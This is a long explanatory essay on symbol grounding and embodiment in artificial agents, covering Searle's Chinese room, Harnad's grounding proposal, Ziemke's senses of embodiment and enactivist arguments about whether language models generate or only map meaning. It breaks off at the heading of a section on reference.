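# Embodiment and the grounding of meaning in artificial agents

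## What are grounding and embodiment?

Grounding is whatever connects a symbol, such as a word, to the thing it is about, so that its meaning does not consist only of links to other symbols. Embodiment means having a body through which an agent senses and acts on its surroundings. Philosophers and cognitive scientists discuss the two together because a body is the most obvious way to connect words to the world. A child, for example, can learn what "hot" means by feeling the heat of a stove. Computers raise the question of whether there are other ways, since a program can answer questions about stoves, often very well, without ever having been near one. People were arguing about whether a program's words mean anything to the program, or only to the people who read them, long before the present generation of AI systems.

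Most of the vocabulary of that dispute comes from two papers, "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) by the philosopher John Searle and "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990) by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, and from a longer, less orderly literature on what it takes to have a body.

### The Chinese room

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers were claiming by the late 1970s that computers understood at least some natural language. The American philosopher John Searle took as his example a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the story left unstated. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could use its stored information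 about what usually happens in restaurants to answer no, as a person would. Enthusiasts thought such answers showed that the program literally understood the story.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested the claim by imagining himself doing the program's work. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match Chinese symbols purely by shape and which symbols to hand back in response to those he receives. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", the symbols he returns "answers", and the rules "the program". Eventually he becomes so quick at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

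The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To an outside observer, his Chinese answers are just as good as his English ones. But in English he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas in Chinese he knows only which squiggle to put after which. He still has everything for the Chinese that the computer has. Searle concluded that if he can run the whole program without understanding any Chinese, then running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

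This conclusion is narrower than its reputation, because Searle accepted that machines can think. He regarded human beings as machines of a certain sort, and he thought that an artefact that duplicated the relevant causal powers of a brain would think too. He left it as an empirical question whether the artefact would have to use the brain's chemistry. His argument also does not depend on the man being only one component of a larger system. He imagined the man memorising the rules, doing all the matching in his head and working outdoors, and said that the man would still understand nothing of the Chinese. He gave much the same answer to those who wanted to put the computer inside a robot.

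### Original and derived meaning

Philosophers would say that the Chinese symbols lack intentionality for the man in the room. Speaks (2007) explains in *Intentionality* that the closest thing to a synonym is "aboutness". Intentionality in this sense has no special connection with intending to do things.

Things can be about something in two ways. When a woman looks out of the window and thinks that it is raining, her thought is about the weather whether or not anyone interprets it. A blue teardrop on a weather map is about the weather only because mapmakers adopted that sign and readers know the convention. The thought has original meaning (also called "intrinsic" or "underived"), which belongs to a state in its own right, while the teardrop has derived meaning, which comes from an interpreter. Some philosophers deny that anything has original meaning, even human thoughts, but they still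 use the distinction to state their view.

Searle thought computers have only derived intentionality. In his view, whatever intentionality they appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, or that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature. Searle's explanation was that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so we easily apply to tools the words we use for our own purposes. He thought such remarks prove nothing about the tools themselves. But they suggest a separate idea, that tool and user belong together and that the user contributes the meaning.

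### The symbol grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's argument into a question for people who build models of the mind. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990), he asked how the interpretation of a system's symbols could become intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

He defined symbol systems strictly. Their tokens are arbitrary physical marks, like the numeral 7, which does not look like seven of anything. Explicit rules, themselves made of tokens, govern how the tokens combine and recombine, and these rules apply only to the tokens' shapes, not their meanings. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, so that its strings can stand for objects or describe states of affairs. A program that plays chess by explicit rules meets this definition, but a thermostat does not. The thermostat's behaviour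 fits the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no string of tokens that expresses the rule and could be taken apart and recombined with others.

Harnad illustrated the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. In the first version of his example, an adult tries to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. She looks up one string of unknown characters, finds more unknown characters, looks those up, and can keep doing this without learning what any of them mean. Her task is hard but perhaps not impossible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts under somewhat similar conditions. Harnad thought they succeed because they already have a first language and a life's experience of the world, and can guess what an ancient people is likely to have written about.

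A learner with no first language would have to learn Chinese from the dictionary alone. Harnad considered this impossible, and he thought it accurately represented the situation of a purely symbolic model of the mind. In a footnote, he added that the task would be just as impossible with the entire body of Chinese literature, every computer program, and anything else that can be written in symbols.

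### Harnad's proposed solution

Harnad's solution begins with two things that people can do with a horse. They can tell it apart from another horse and judge how similar the two are, which he calls discrimination. They can also assign it to a category, recognizing it as a horse and not a mule or a donkey, which he calls identification. He argues that the two abilities need different internal representations.

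Iconic representations are enough for discrimination. They are internal analogues of the patterns that objects produce on the sense organs, such as the many shapes that horses produce on the retina. A system can detect that two horses differ, and by how much, by superimposing their icons and measuring the mismatch. Icons are not enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into each other, so having icons of horses and mules does not by itself sort them into the two categories.

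The second step is therefore to filter each icon into a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from non-members that might be confused with them. Evolution may have supplied a few of these filters, but it could hardly have supplied one for every category people would need, so Harnad expected most of them to be learned. He proposed that a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections change in strength with experience, could do the learning. A trainer shows the network many icons and corrects it when it gives the wrong name, and the network gradually adjusts until it responds to the distinguishing features. It can then apply the name "horse" to horses but not to mules.

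So far, on Harnad's own account, nothing means anything. An icon of a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. The name "horse", given reliably when horses are about, is an entry in what he called "an inert taxonomy". Meaning comes in at the third step, where the names combine into symbolic representations, strings that state how categories relate. His example is:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

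Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, but has never seen a zebra, could identify one from the description "a horse with stripes". The word "zebra" needs no sensory training because it inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad held that the rest of a language can grow from an elementary set of grounded names by combining them in this way. A word such as "debt" would presumably need a much longer chain of definitions, but that chain would also have to end at names tied to the senses.

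Harnad proposed two tests of whether a system's symbols are grounded. The formal test is whether the system meets the definition of a symbol system, and the behavioural test is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. The behavioural test demands much more than the one the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. Harnad's version, the Total Turing Test, adds everything that people can do with objects, so it requires a robot. He admitted that even a system that passed might lack subjective meaning, but he thought no better test was available.

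Harnad also limited the symbol grounding problem to the modelling of minds, a restriction that later writers often forget. Someone who only wants a useful machine, such as an automated dictionary, has no reason to demand that its symbols mean anything to it, though Harnad suspected that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics. He makes the same point about language models in his blog post *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, where he reminds a chatbot that understanding and meaning matter for cognitive modelling and not for a tool's functionality.

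Harnad proposes an entirely sensory solution, but the problem itself does not require one. In the broad sense, grounding is any connection between a symbol and something other than symbols, and much of the later argument is about which connections are sufficient.

### How a language model is trained

That argument now centres on language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers first train it to predict text. They collect an enormous quantity of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an arbitrary identifying number. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "the kettle began to", it might give "boil" a probability of 0.3 and "sing" 0.1. The training procedure checks which token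 came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability, which is about 1.2 for "boil" and 2.3 for "sing". It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats these steps over a vast number of tokens. The resulting network can continue almost any text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. To make it do so, engineers train it further on examples of good answers, then on human preferences, by having people compare answers and adjusting the weights so that the preferred kind becomes more likely. Often they add tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematical problems or code that has to run. Many models also learn from images, which the system converts into numbers that the network can process alongside those for words.

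Harnad's 1990 definition does not fit such a network neatly. He denied that neural networks are symbol systems, because their patterns of connection do not decompose and recombine according to a formal syntax. He listed freedom from the grounding problem among their advantages, as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. But in the first stage of training, a text-only model takes in and produces only symbols. In that respect it resembles Harnad's learner, who has the whole of Chinese literature and nothing else.

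### Mapping and generating meaning

The height of the liquid in an outdoor thermometer varies with the air temperature, so its reading is connected to something beyond other symbols. But people decided what that connection was for. A manufacturer marked the scale, and a householder consults it before choosing a coat. If the scale has slipped and the thermometer reads 2 degrees when the air is 8 degrees, the reading is wrong by their standards, but the error does not harm the thermometer.

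A mouse under the same window is too cold. It is losing heat and will die unless it shivers, eats or finds shelter. The cold is bad for the mouse whether or not anybody is watching, and no user has set the standard by which its response succeeds or fails. The thermometer maps meaning, in that it relates one thing to another, but someone else decides what the relation is for and what makes it correct. The mouse generates meaning, in that it makes things significant for itself and has its own stake in getting them right.

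Adding a motor to a device is not enough to move it from the first class to the second. A thermostat switches on the heating in response to its reading, but the 20-degree target is the householder's preference, and the thermostat loses nothing if it fails and the house freezes.

The distinction between mapping and generating meaning is close to the one between derived and original meaning, and either would separate the thermometer from the mouse. The newer distinction adds the idea of a stake, which means that things can go well or badly for the system itself. Searle required a thing with original meaning to have the right causal powers, but he did not say that it had to have a stake in anything. Harnad required the capacity to sort and describe the world. A robot that reliably told zebras from horses, and met his two tests in all other respects, would have intrinsic meaning on his account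 even if nothing in its own existence depended on zebras. It would still not meet the standard for generating meaning. Enactivists, who hold that mind consists in the activity of a living being that maintains itself in an environment, treat the stake as central.

### Senses of embodiment

Harnad's robot and the mouse both have bodies, but evidently in different senses. Michael Anderson's 2003 review put physical grounding at the centre of research on embodied cognition, yet the field has never agreed on what a body is. *What Is Embodied Cognition (EC)?* reports that the philosopher Larry Shapiro prefers to call embodied cognition a research programme rather than a theory, because its commitments remain "fairly nebulous". Some researchers study how bodily processes contribute to thinking, others how the body shapes the content of thoughts, and others how body and environment interact.

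The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke asked what kind of body embodied cognition requires. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003), he found six answers in the literature, four of which can be ordered roughly from weak to strong.

The weakest notion of embodiment requires only causal coupling. On a definition that Ziemke takes from Tom Quick and colleagues, a system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can disturb the state of the other. This definition doesn't require a physical body, and the computer scientist Stan Franklin accordingly counted software agents as embodied. But Quick's group also gave the example of a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, which the wind wears down and which in turn deflects the wind. Few cognitive scientists would consider the outcrop a cognitive system. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system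 embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to define embodiment in a way that excluded such trivial cases.

A second sense requires a physical body. It excludes software agents, if we ignore the hardware they run on, but still includes the outcrop, tables and chairs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks set a stricter requirement, that an intelligent system should connect to the world through sensors, which detect things, and actuators, which produce movement. Ziemke mentions this idea but does not make it a separate class, arguing that it is hard to say how a sensor differs from any other channel through which the world disturbs a system. *Embodied AI as Science* raises the worry that many researchers overemphasise the physical body when they model cognition, partly because of their engineering concerns.

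Ziemke calls the next type "organismoid" embodiment, meaning a body with form, senses and limbs like an animal's. The likeness can be slight. One group of researchers built a small wheeled robot to study how crickets find each other by song, and almost its only resemblance to a cricket was that its two microphones sat as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the internal processing the robot needed to respond to the right frequencies. Humanoid robots such as Cog are at the other extreme. Brooks's group built Cog because they believed that studying human-level cognition requires human-like artefacts. Ziemke remarks that if people understand "grasping an idea" through their experience of grasping objects, a robot without a hand could hardly be expected to understand the phrase.

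The strongest of the four senses applies only to living bodies. It comes from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and two later biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined a living system as one whose parts continually produce the processes that produce the parts. A car does not do this, because a factory makes its parts and a mechanic replaces them. Von Uexküll also argued that a machine follows the rules of the people who built it rather than its own. Ziemke accepts that robots that learn have since weakened this contrast, but he doubts that anyone can put such strong autonomy into a system from outside. He does not rule out a future artefact that produces and repairs itself.

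| Sense of embodiment | What it requires | Something that qualifies | Something that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal coupling | System and environment can change each other | A software agent, a granite outcrop | A system sealed off from all influence |
| Physical body | A material body | A chair, a wheeled robot | A software agent, considered apart from its hardware |
| Animal-like body | Form, senses or limbs like an organism's | The cricket robot, Cog | A chair |
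| Living body | A body that produces and maintains itself | A cricket, a bacterium | Cog |

Ziemke's two remaining senses do not belong to this series. Historical embodiment requires that a system's present fit with its environment result from its history in that environment. All living things have it and most machines do not, but Riegler accepted that a computer program could have it if the program had organised itself instead of following an explicit design. Social embodiment concerns the role of posture, gesture and facial expression in interactions between people, and does not specify what kind of body could take part.

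The question "Must an agent be embodied in order to mean anything?" therefore depends on what "embodied" means. If it means causally coupled to the world, the answer is trivially yes, because something that neither affected its surroundings nor was affected by them would not be an agent. A chatbot meets this requirement whenever someone types to it and reads the reply. If it means having a physical body, a yes would rule out the chatbot, at least considered as software, but not a delivery robot. If it means having an animal-like body, the answer may vary from word to word, because a machine without hands might miss something about "grasp" but nothing about "prime number". If it means having a living body, a yes would rule out every robot yet built, though a bacterium would meet the requirement. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a chatbot, yet one may call it embodied because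 it exchanges messages with the world and the other may deny this because it is not alive.

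## Why might only a living body generate meaning?

A bacterium has to keep acting to stay alive, whereas the robot Cog could be switched off for years and still be Cog. Enactivists think this difference explains why sugar can mean something to a bacterium while nothing means anything to a robot. Their view goes back to *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, describes its central idea as the bringing forth of a world, and compares it with the philosopher Alva Noë's idea that people enact presence. Noë also calls his account "enactive", but it is a theory of perception as skilled exploration with a moving body and does not start from what keeps a body alive.

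Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, applied that tradition to robots. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A living thing has to keep acting in order to go on existing.
2. Its surroundings are therefore good or bad for it, depending on whether they help or hinder it in going on.
3. Being good or bad for something in this way is the first form of meaning.
4. A machine whose existence does not depend on its own activity has no such stake, so nothing is good or bad for it.

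Enactivists conclude that such a machine can at most map meaning. This conclusion also requires that all later forms of meaning, including the meanings of words, depend on the bacterium's kind. Otherwise, a machine might lack that kind of meaning and still have another.

### An organism has to keep going

The idea that living things must act to exist comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. He compared organisms with feedback machines, which adjust what they do in response to what they sense. Such a machine may be running or at rest, and "in either state the machine exists", but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". A robot vacuum cleaner left in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery still exists and can be recharged, whereas a mouse dies if its chemistry stops for that long.

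Enactivists call this condition precariousness. An organism does not depend on any particular atoms, since it can replace nearly all of them and remain the same organism, but it needs a constant supply of new ones. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom". The contrast with machines is not entirely sharp, because some bacteria form spores that shut down almost all activity for years and then revive, though even a spore had to build itself first.

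Varela and Maturana made the idea more exact by defining a living system as one whose parts keep producing the processes that produce them. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production, and also required the parts to mark the system off from its surroundings. The standard example is a single cell, whose chemical reactions build a membrane that keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

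Varela later dropped the requirement that the processes be chemical. He counted a system as autonomous if its processes depend on each other for their existence and together form a recognisable unit. Froese and Ziemke call this property constitutive autonomy. It applies to whole animals, and Varela also applied it to the nervous and immune systems. This broader definition allows for a machine that produces itself without being biologically alive.

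### What sugar is to a bacterium

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line for a moment, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction more or less at random. Receptors on its surface detect certain sugars and other chemicals. If the concentration of a sugar has risen over the last few seconds, the bacterium tumbles less often and so swims further in the same direction. Over many runs it drifts towards the sugar.

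Varela and Thompson both used the example of bacteria feeding on sugar. Sugar has its molecular structure whether or not there are any bacteria, but it is food because bacteria need it to keep producing themselves. Froese and Ziemke therefore place meaning in the relation between organism and environment. They add that this relation is lopsided, since it exists only as long as the organism keeps itself going. Enactivists call the organism's evaluation of its surroundings "sense-making".

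The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed that autopoiesis alone cannot explain how events can be better or worse for an organism. A system either produces itself or it does not, so by that standard every event that a bacterium survives is equally good for it, even hunger, mild poisoning or slight overheating. The event that kills it is not bad for it either, because the bacterium no longer exists.

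Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units, and the store is at 14 and falling by 1 unit a minute. The cell is still producing itself, so by the all-or-nothing standard nothing is wrong, although it has four minutes to live. Di Paolo's solution starts from a system's viability set, the range of states it can survive, which here is every value from 10 upwards. He says a system has adaptivity if, near the edge of that range, it can distinguish changes that move it towards the edge from those that move it away, and can act to slow or reverse the dangerous ones. An adaptive cell would respond to the falling store before it reached 10, perhaps by swimming further between tumbles. Things can then be better or worse for the cell by degrees. Froese and Ziemke conclude that sense-making requires both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity, though they do not claim that the two are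 enough for agency.

The bacterium is a less clear example than this suggests, because *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, as the biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969. An enactivist can call this a mistake by the bacterium's own standard, since it wastes energy that the bacterium needs. A sceptic will point out that the receptors respond to a molecule's shape, regardless of whether the molecule is useful, much as Searle in his room responded to the shapes of Chinese characters.

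### Why a hunger signal is not hunger

Jonas tested his view on a target-seeking torpedo, whose perceptions guide its movements. He thought the torpedo had no self that could have a purpose, because perception and movement do not amount to purposive action unless there is a "center of concern" between them. In his view, anything that has concerns must at least be concerned with continuing to exist, and the torpedo plays no part in its own continued existence.

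The American philosopher John Haugeland made a similar complaint more bluntly, saying that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". His remark leaves open what giving a damn would require, but Jonas thought it required metabolism.

An engineer might try to supply the missing concern. The researcher Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that these inputs influence the robot's behaviour, but say that describing it as wanting a drink is at best a metaphor. In their view, the inputs only make the link between sensors and motors more complicated. The designer decided that a certain number should stand for thirst. The robot's parts do not need water, and it would not be harmed if the number stayed high for a month.

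Froese and Ziemke use the example of a robot to argue that a standard of success can be external even when a machine meets it by its own efforts. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had proposed that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that keep it within a "viability constraint". Their example was a robot on a table that must keep moving without falling off. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. By that definition, the robot stops being cognitive as soon as it crosses the middle, although nothing has changed for the robot, only for the experimenter who made the rule.

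The example is convincing about the line down the middle but less so about the edge, because a fall could smash the robot. Even then, the robot is more like a vase than a mouse, because it can break but did not make its body and does not continually remake it.

### Does a stake amount to meaning?

Some critics accept enactivists' descriptions of organisms but reject the conclusions they draw from them. *Living systems* agrees with enactivists that organisms and their environments continually influence each other, but argues that this does not justify their talk of purposes. It contrasts enactivism with the original theory of autopoiesis, which it reads as keeping to a strictly naturalistic description. A biologist can describe the bacterium's receptors, tumbling and membrane, and can add that its reactions will stop if the sugar runs out. To the critic, nothing in that description shows that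 running out of sugar is *bad for* the bacterium, only that the bacterium's end follows.

A candle flame suggests that self-production alone is not enough for meaning. The flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it needs, and it goes out if it stops doing so, yet few people would say that a draught means anything to it. An enactivist can reply that the flame lacks adaptivity, since it does not detect that it is going out and act to recover. But a thermostat detects and corrects deviations, and enactivists say that this is not enough for it to have concerns. They therefore need to explain why self-production and regulation together should generate meaning when neither does alone.

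Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that the link between a precarious metabolism and a meaningful perspective is not logically necessary, and they suggest judging it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. They also appeal to experience. Each person knows from her own case what it is for things to matter to a living being, and it seems reasonable to extend this to other animals. The extension is easy for a mouse but much harder for a bacterium, which has no nervous system and gives little sign of experience. This is awkward because, according to the argument, meaning starts with bacteria.

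### Is survival just another goal?

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, note that every intelligent agent so far has been a living organism but deny that intelligence therefore requires life. They describe survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". Survival requires intelligence because the physical world is complex and keeps changing, and they argue that a complex enough goal in a complex enough digital environment would require it too.

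This is plausible as a claim about intelligence, and an enactivist could accept much of it. But Ma and Narayanan also say that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals. Because they separate intelligence from caring, their argument does not answer Haugeland's complaint.

Enactivists can also deny that survival is a goal like any other. A chess program can lose every game and still play another, but an organism that dies can have no further goals. Survival is therefore a precondition of an organism's other goals, but that does not make it the source of their meaning. A chess program cannot play without electricity, and nobody infers that its moves are about electricity. People also sometimes value other things above their own survival. A hunger striker refuses food because a political cause matters more to her, and an account that starts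 from metabolism has to explain how the cause came to matter so much.

Another objection is that the bacterium did not choose its goals any more than the thermostat did, because natural selection shaped its receptors as an engineer shapes a sensor. Thompson replies, in a passage Froese and Ziemke quote, that natural selection presupposes individuals that already maintain and reproduce themselves. It can favour one self-maintaining bacterium over another, but it does not explain why self-maintaining things exist in the first place. This is a fair reply about the origin of organisms, but it is less clear that it shows the particular preference for sugar is the bacterium's own.

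Ma and Narayanan point out that the same computation can run on different hardware and give the same result, and they infer that the computer's physical form is irrelevant to the agent. But to an enactivist, the same fact means that the program has no body whose fate could matter to it.

### The room-temperature argument

In *Questioning Computationalism*, Demski reports an argument Sahil made to him that illustrates this indifference with a story. A woman lies in bed, adjusting the blankets and perhaps opening a window to keep her body at a comfortable temperature. Without her knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans every molecule of her and her surroundings and runs a perfect simulation of them on a computer. The simulated woman goes on adjusting simulated blankets and opening a simulated window.

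The alien computer also has to stay within a certain temperature range. If it overheats, it will stop, and so will the simulated woman. But Sahil argues that when she thinks about temperature, she is thinking about the temperature of her simulated room. If she opens the window just as the computer begins to overheat, this will not cool the computer. She still cares about staying alive, but her caring is no longer connected to what keeps her alive. Sahil calls this a "failure of integration". He blames the fact that the same program can run on many different kinds of hardware, which defenders of computation usually count as a strength.

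He applies the same reasoning to a familiar thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with tiny computers that do the same job. Defenders of the computational view say that she would notice no difference. But suppose she falls ill and goes to hospital. Her new neurons may need different care, and an MRI scanner might damage them. She cannot look after herself properly unless somebody has told her about them, but knowing about them changes how she thinks and behaves, so the replacement is no longer a perfect copy.

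Demski accepts that this exposes a technical flaw in some arguments for the computational view, but he thinks the flaw is easy to repair. Someone could tell the simulated woman about the computer, and she could then ask for its temperature and act on it. Sahil expects this to be harder than Demski does, though he does not say it is impossible. He predicts that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very wilfully.

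Demski's reply works well for her because she already cares about living. Patients do something similar when they start to watch what they eat after a doctor tells them they have high blood pressure, which they cannot feel. Information can direct an existing concern to a new object. It is much less obvious that information could create concern in a system that had none, and Jonas and Demski would disagree about that case.

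The story also has less to do with meaning than it first seems. As Sahil describes her, the simulated woman's thoughts about temperature refer to the temperature in her simulation. She just doesn't know about the computer running it. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect artificial agents to be bad at looking after their hardware, but it does not show that their words are meaningless.

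Sahil and Demski come closer to the enactivist question when they discuss sensors. Sahil says that a machine's sensors can pass on causal information but cannot pass on care. Demski points to reinforcement learning, in which a system receives observations about its situation and also learns from a numerical reward that shapes what it goes on to pursue. Sahil replies that it is unclear what kind of caring this is. He puts great weight on people born with a condition in which they detect pain but feel no urge to avoid it, many of whom die before adulthood. He thinks they show that knowing about damage is different from minding it. Demski thinks these people lack feedback that would rule out bad hypotheses, so they have to rely on their prior expectations, and evolution has not given people expectations that cope well with the condition. A reward signal at least changes the system that receives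 it, which Parisi's fixed hunger input need not do, but the system will not fall apart if the rewards stop.

### Machines with something to lose

If the problem is that machines have nothing to lose, engineers could try to build machines with something to lose. According to Demski, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the computational view of the mind for most of his career but became interested late in life in how brains use energy. Dennett compared a computer chip to a communist economy, because the power supply feeds every transistor, useful or not. He compared the brain to a capitalist economy in which neurons have to work for their food, and he suggested that this striving might be essential to intelligence. Demski doubts the biology, because neurons receive some support from the body anyway and he does not think idle ones die. He also wondered at first why software could not simulate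 the competition, as genetic algorithms have done for decades.

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that have to regulate their own condition. They modeled the idea on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within the range it can survive. They suggested making the robot's body from soft materials fitted with sensors, so that it would be easy to damage and the robot could register the damage. Unlike Parisi's robot, such a robot would have a reason to avoid sharp edges, because a torn skin would actually impair it.

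This would probably meet only half of Froese and Ziemke's standard for sense-making. They allow that engineers can study adaptivity on its own, with a viability range set by the designer, but they think a system has its own goals only if it also produces its own identity. A soft robot that people cast, assemble and mend does not produce its own identity. They call this requirement "the hard problem of enactive AI" because it is so demanding. A designer who specifies the agent has already settled what it is. Artificial evolution does not avoid the problem, because somebody must first specify roughly what sort of individual is to evolve. Froese and Ziemke propose that engineers instead design an environment in which an agent forms by itself, somewhat as the first cells must have formed.

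Man and Damasio's soft robot needs vulnerability and self-regulation, which engineers can build in, whereas Froese and Ziemke's requirement concerns how the vulnerable system came to exist and what keeps it in existence. Froese and Ziemke also expect a practical benefit. In an ordinary machine, the mechanism that does the maintenance can itself break down, but a system that maintains its whole organisation maintains that mechanism too. If a soft robot proved equally resilient, its behaviour would give no reason to require self-production, and enactivists would have to defend the requirement on philosophical grounds alone.

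### From sugar to sentences

Enactivists hold that a single notion of sense-making extends from a bacterium seeking sugar to human conversation. For language models, the relevant end of this range is conversation, since they use words such as "mortgage" and "square root". Kartasheva, in *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, finds that extending the notion this far has fragmented the theory, as authors have applied the term to biology, movement, social life, language and questions of existence. She adds that this fragmentation makes it hard to say where conversations between people and AI systems belong. *Breathing new life into cognitive science* defends the continuity of life and mind, but only if social interaction also helps to constitute people's cognitive abilities. On that view, being alive is not enough to explain how words get their meaning.

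In 2024, Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann described language as something people do. They call it "languaging", whereas a linguist might speak of a language as a complete thing with a describable structure. They identify embodiment, participation and precariousness as features of this activity that language models lack, and they think all three are probably incompatible in principle with current architectures. For example, someone who promises to repay a loan makes the promise face to face, to a particular friend, who may ask for a date or refuse to lend. If the borrower breaks the promise, she may lose the friend. A model can produce the same sentence without standing to lose anything.

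Precariousness means something somewhat different for the borrower, who risks a friendship, than for the bacterium, which risks death. Enactivists can say that social identities, like bodies, last only as long as people maintain them, and Varela did extend his notion of autonomy to social systems. But then taking part in social life gives the borrower a stake in the promise, and metabolism plays only a background role.

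Birhane and McGann also accuse the engineers of falsely assuming that a language is a complete thing that a model can capture, and that data can capture all of it. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that he knows nobody who would argue that language models are complete in either way. He may be right, but the claim about the three missing features does not depend on anyone holding those assumptions.

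Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov, in *Semi-Participants*, put even more weight on social practice. They combine enactivism with activity theory, a tradition in psychology that explains thinking through shared work with tools. They argue that current models lack the conditions that generate meaning, namely bodily activity in which people use tools and coordinate with each other. In their example of boiling water, a model connects "boil" with "kettle" and "steam" because the words occur together. A person knows the weight of the pot and the sound of bubbling, and has learned not to touch the hot metal, perhaps from a parent in a particular kitchen.

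Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov call language models "semi-participants" in a practice because they handle only the symbolic traces it leaves behind. Full participants help to make the practice's norms and to repair them when they break down. Some models now generate several answers, evaluate them and learn from the result. Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov call this "proto-sense-making", but they think it falls short because the model improves its answers by a standard that people have fixed, whereas full participants can revise the standard itself.

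Some of their evidence is thin. They asked ChatGPT whether one could drink from a cup whose bottom had been removed and fixed over its top. It said no, although one would only need to turn the cup over. One wrong answer from one chatbot shows little about what an architecture can do, and plenty of people would hesitate over the question. They also object that models inherit their meanings from text that people have already interpreted. But children inherit most of their words from other people too, so inheritance alone can't be the problem. The difference would have to be that children go on to dispute and change what they inherit.

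Their conditions, unlike Jonas's, also allow that a model without a metabolism might develop from a semi-participant towards a full one, through self-training and work alongside people.

### A dilemma for enactivists

For a long time, when artificial systems failed whenever a conversation left its script, enactivists could naturally say that they failed because nothing mattered to them. Language models have weakened this argument considerably. *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, a preprint, says that they have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge, which defeated earlier systems. It argues that enactivists must accept either that language models make sense of things without living bodies or that the models' kind of linguistic competence does not require sense-making.

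The preprint directs this at a 2024 book by Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Thompson, who maintain that no AI system comes close to realising relevance. It warns them against saying that a system can be competent without sense-making. If a machine can produce fluent, sensible language without lived experience, it becomes harder to claim that human thinking is intertwined with lived experience. The preprint therefore proposes counting language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, embodied through technology. Enactivists could then work out which aspects of sense-making are universal and which depend on organic life.

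This would preserve the link between language and sense-making but somewhat weaken the idea of sense-making. Varela and Di Paolo used the term to mean a precarious being's evaluation of what is good or bad for it. A model's competence in conversation is no more evidence that it has something at stake than a thermometer's accurate readings are. If only organisms turn out to be precarious, then what the new sense-makers do would count as mapping under the original argument.

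Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, offers an account of how models can be competent without understanding. He distinguishes the context of an utterance, the wider human life in which people use language, from its "co-text", the words around it. A model computes only with co-text. It does well because the patterns in that text come from people who were making sense of their lives as they wrote, and so carry traces of what mattered to them. On this account, linguistic competence depends on sense-making, but the competent system need not do the sense-making itself. A related line of work, which includes Gahrn-Andersen's *Human languaging and large language models* (2026), follows Maturana in treating human language as an ongoing activity rather than a stock of text.

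Durt's answer avoids the dilemma for models trained on human writing, and it explains why human experience could be essential to language even if a machine can use language without having any experience. The answer would be harder to apply to competence acquired without human examples. Ma and Narayanan cite a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games. Go is not a language, and people wrote its rules. But if a group of machines with nothing at stake developed a language among themselves, without any human text, and used it to solve problems as flexibly as people do, Durt could not trace their competence to anybody's sense-making.

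## Can words learned from text alone refer to the world?

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it picks out. A road sign can refer to Paris although nothing matters to the sign, so reference does not obviously require caring about anything. Even if enactivists are right that only living beings generate meaning, a language model's words might still refer to things.

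A road sign gets its reference from the people who put it up and the drivers who read it. When a text-only model is asked to name the capital of France and outputs "Paris", nobody denies that the reader takes the word to refer to a city. The dispute is about whether the word would refer to the city however the reader interpreted it and, if so, whether that reference comes from the word's history or from something inside the model.

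### The octopus on the cable
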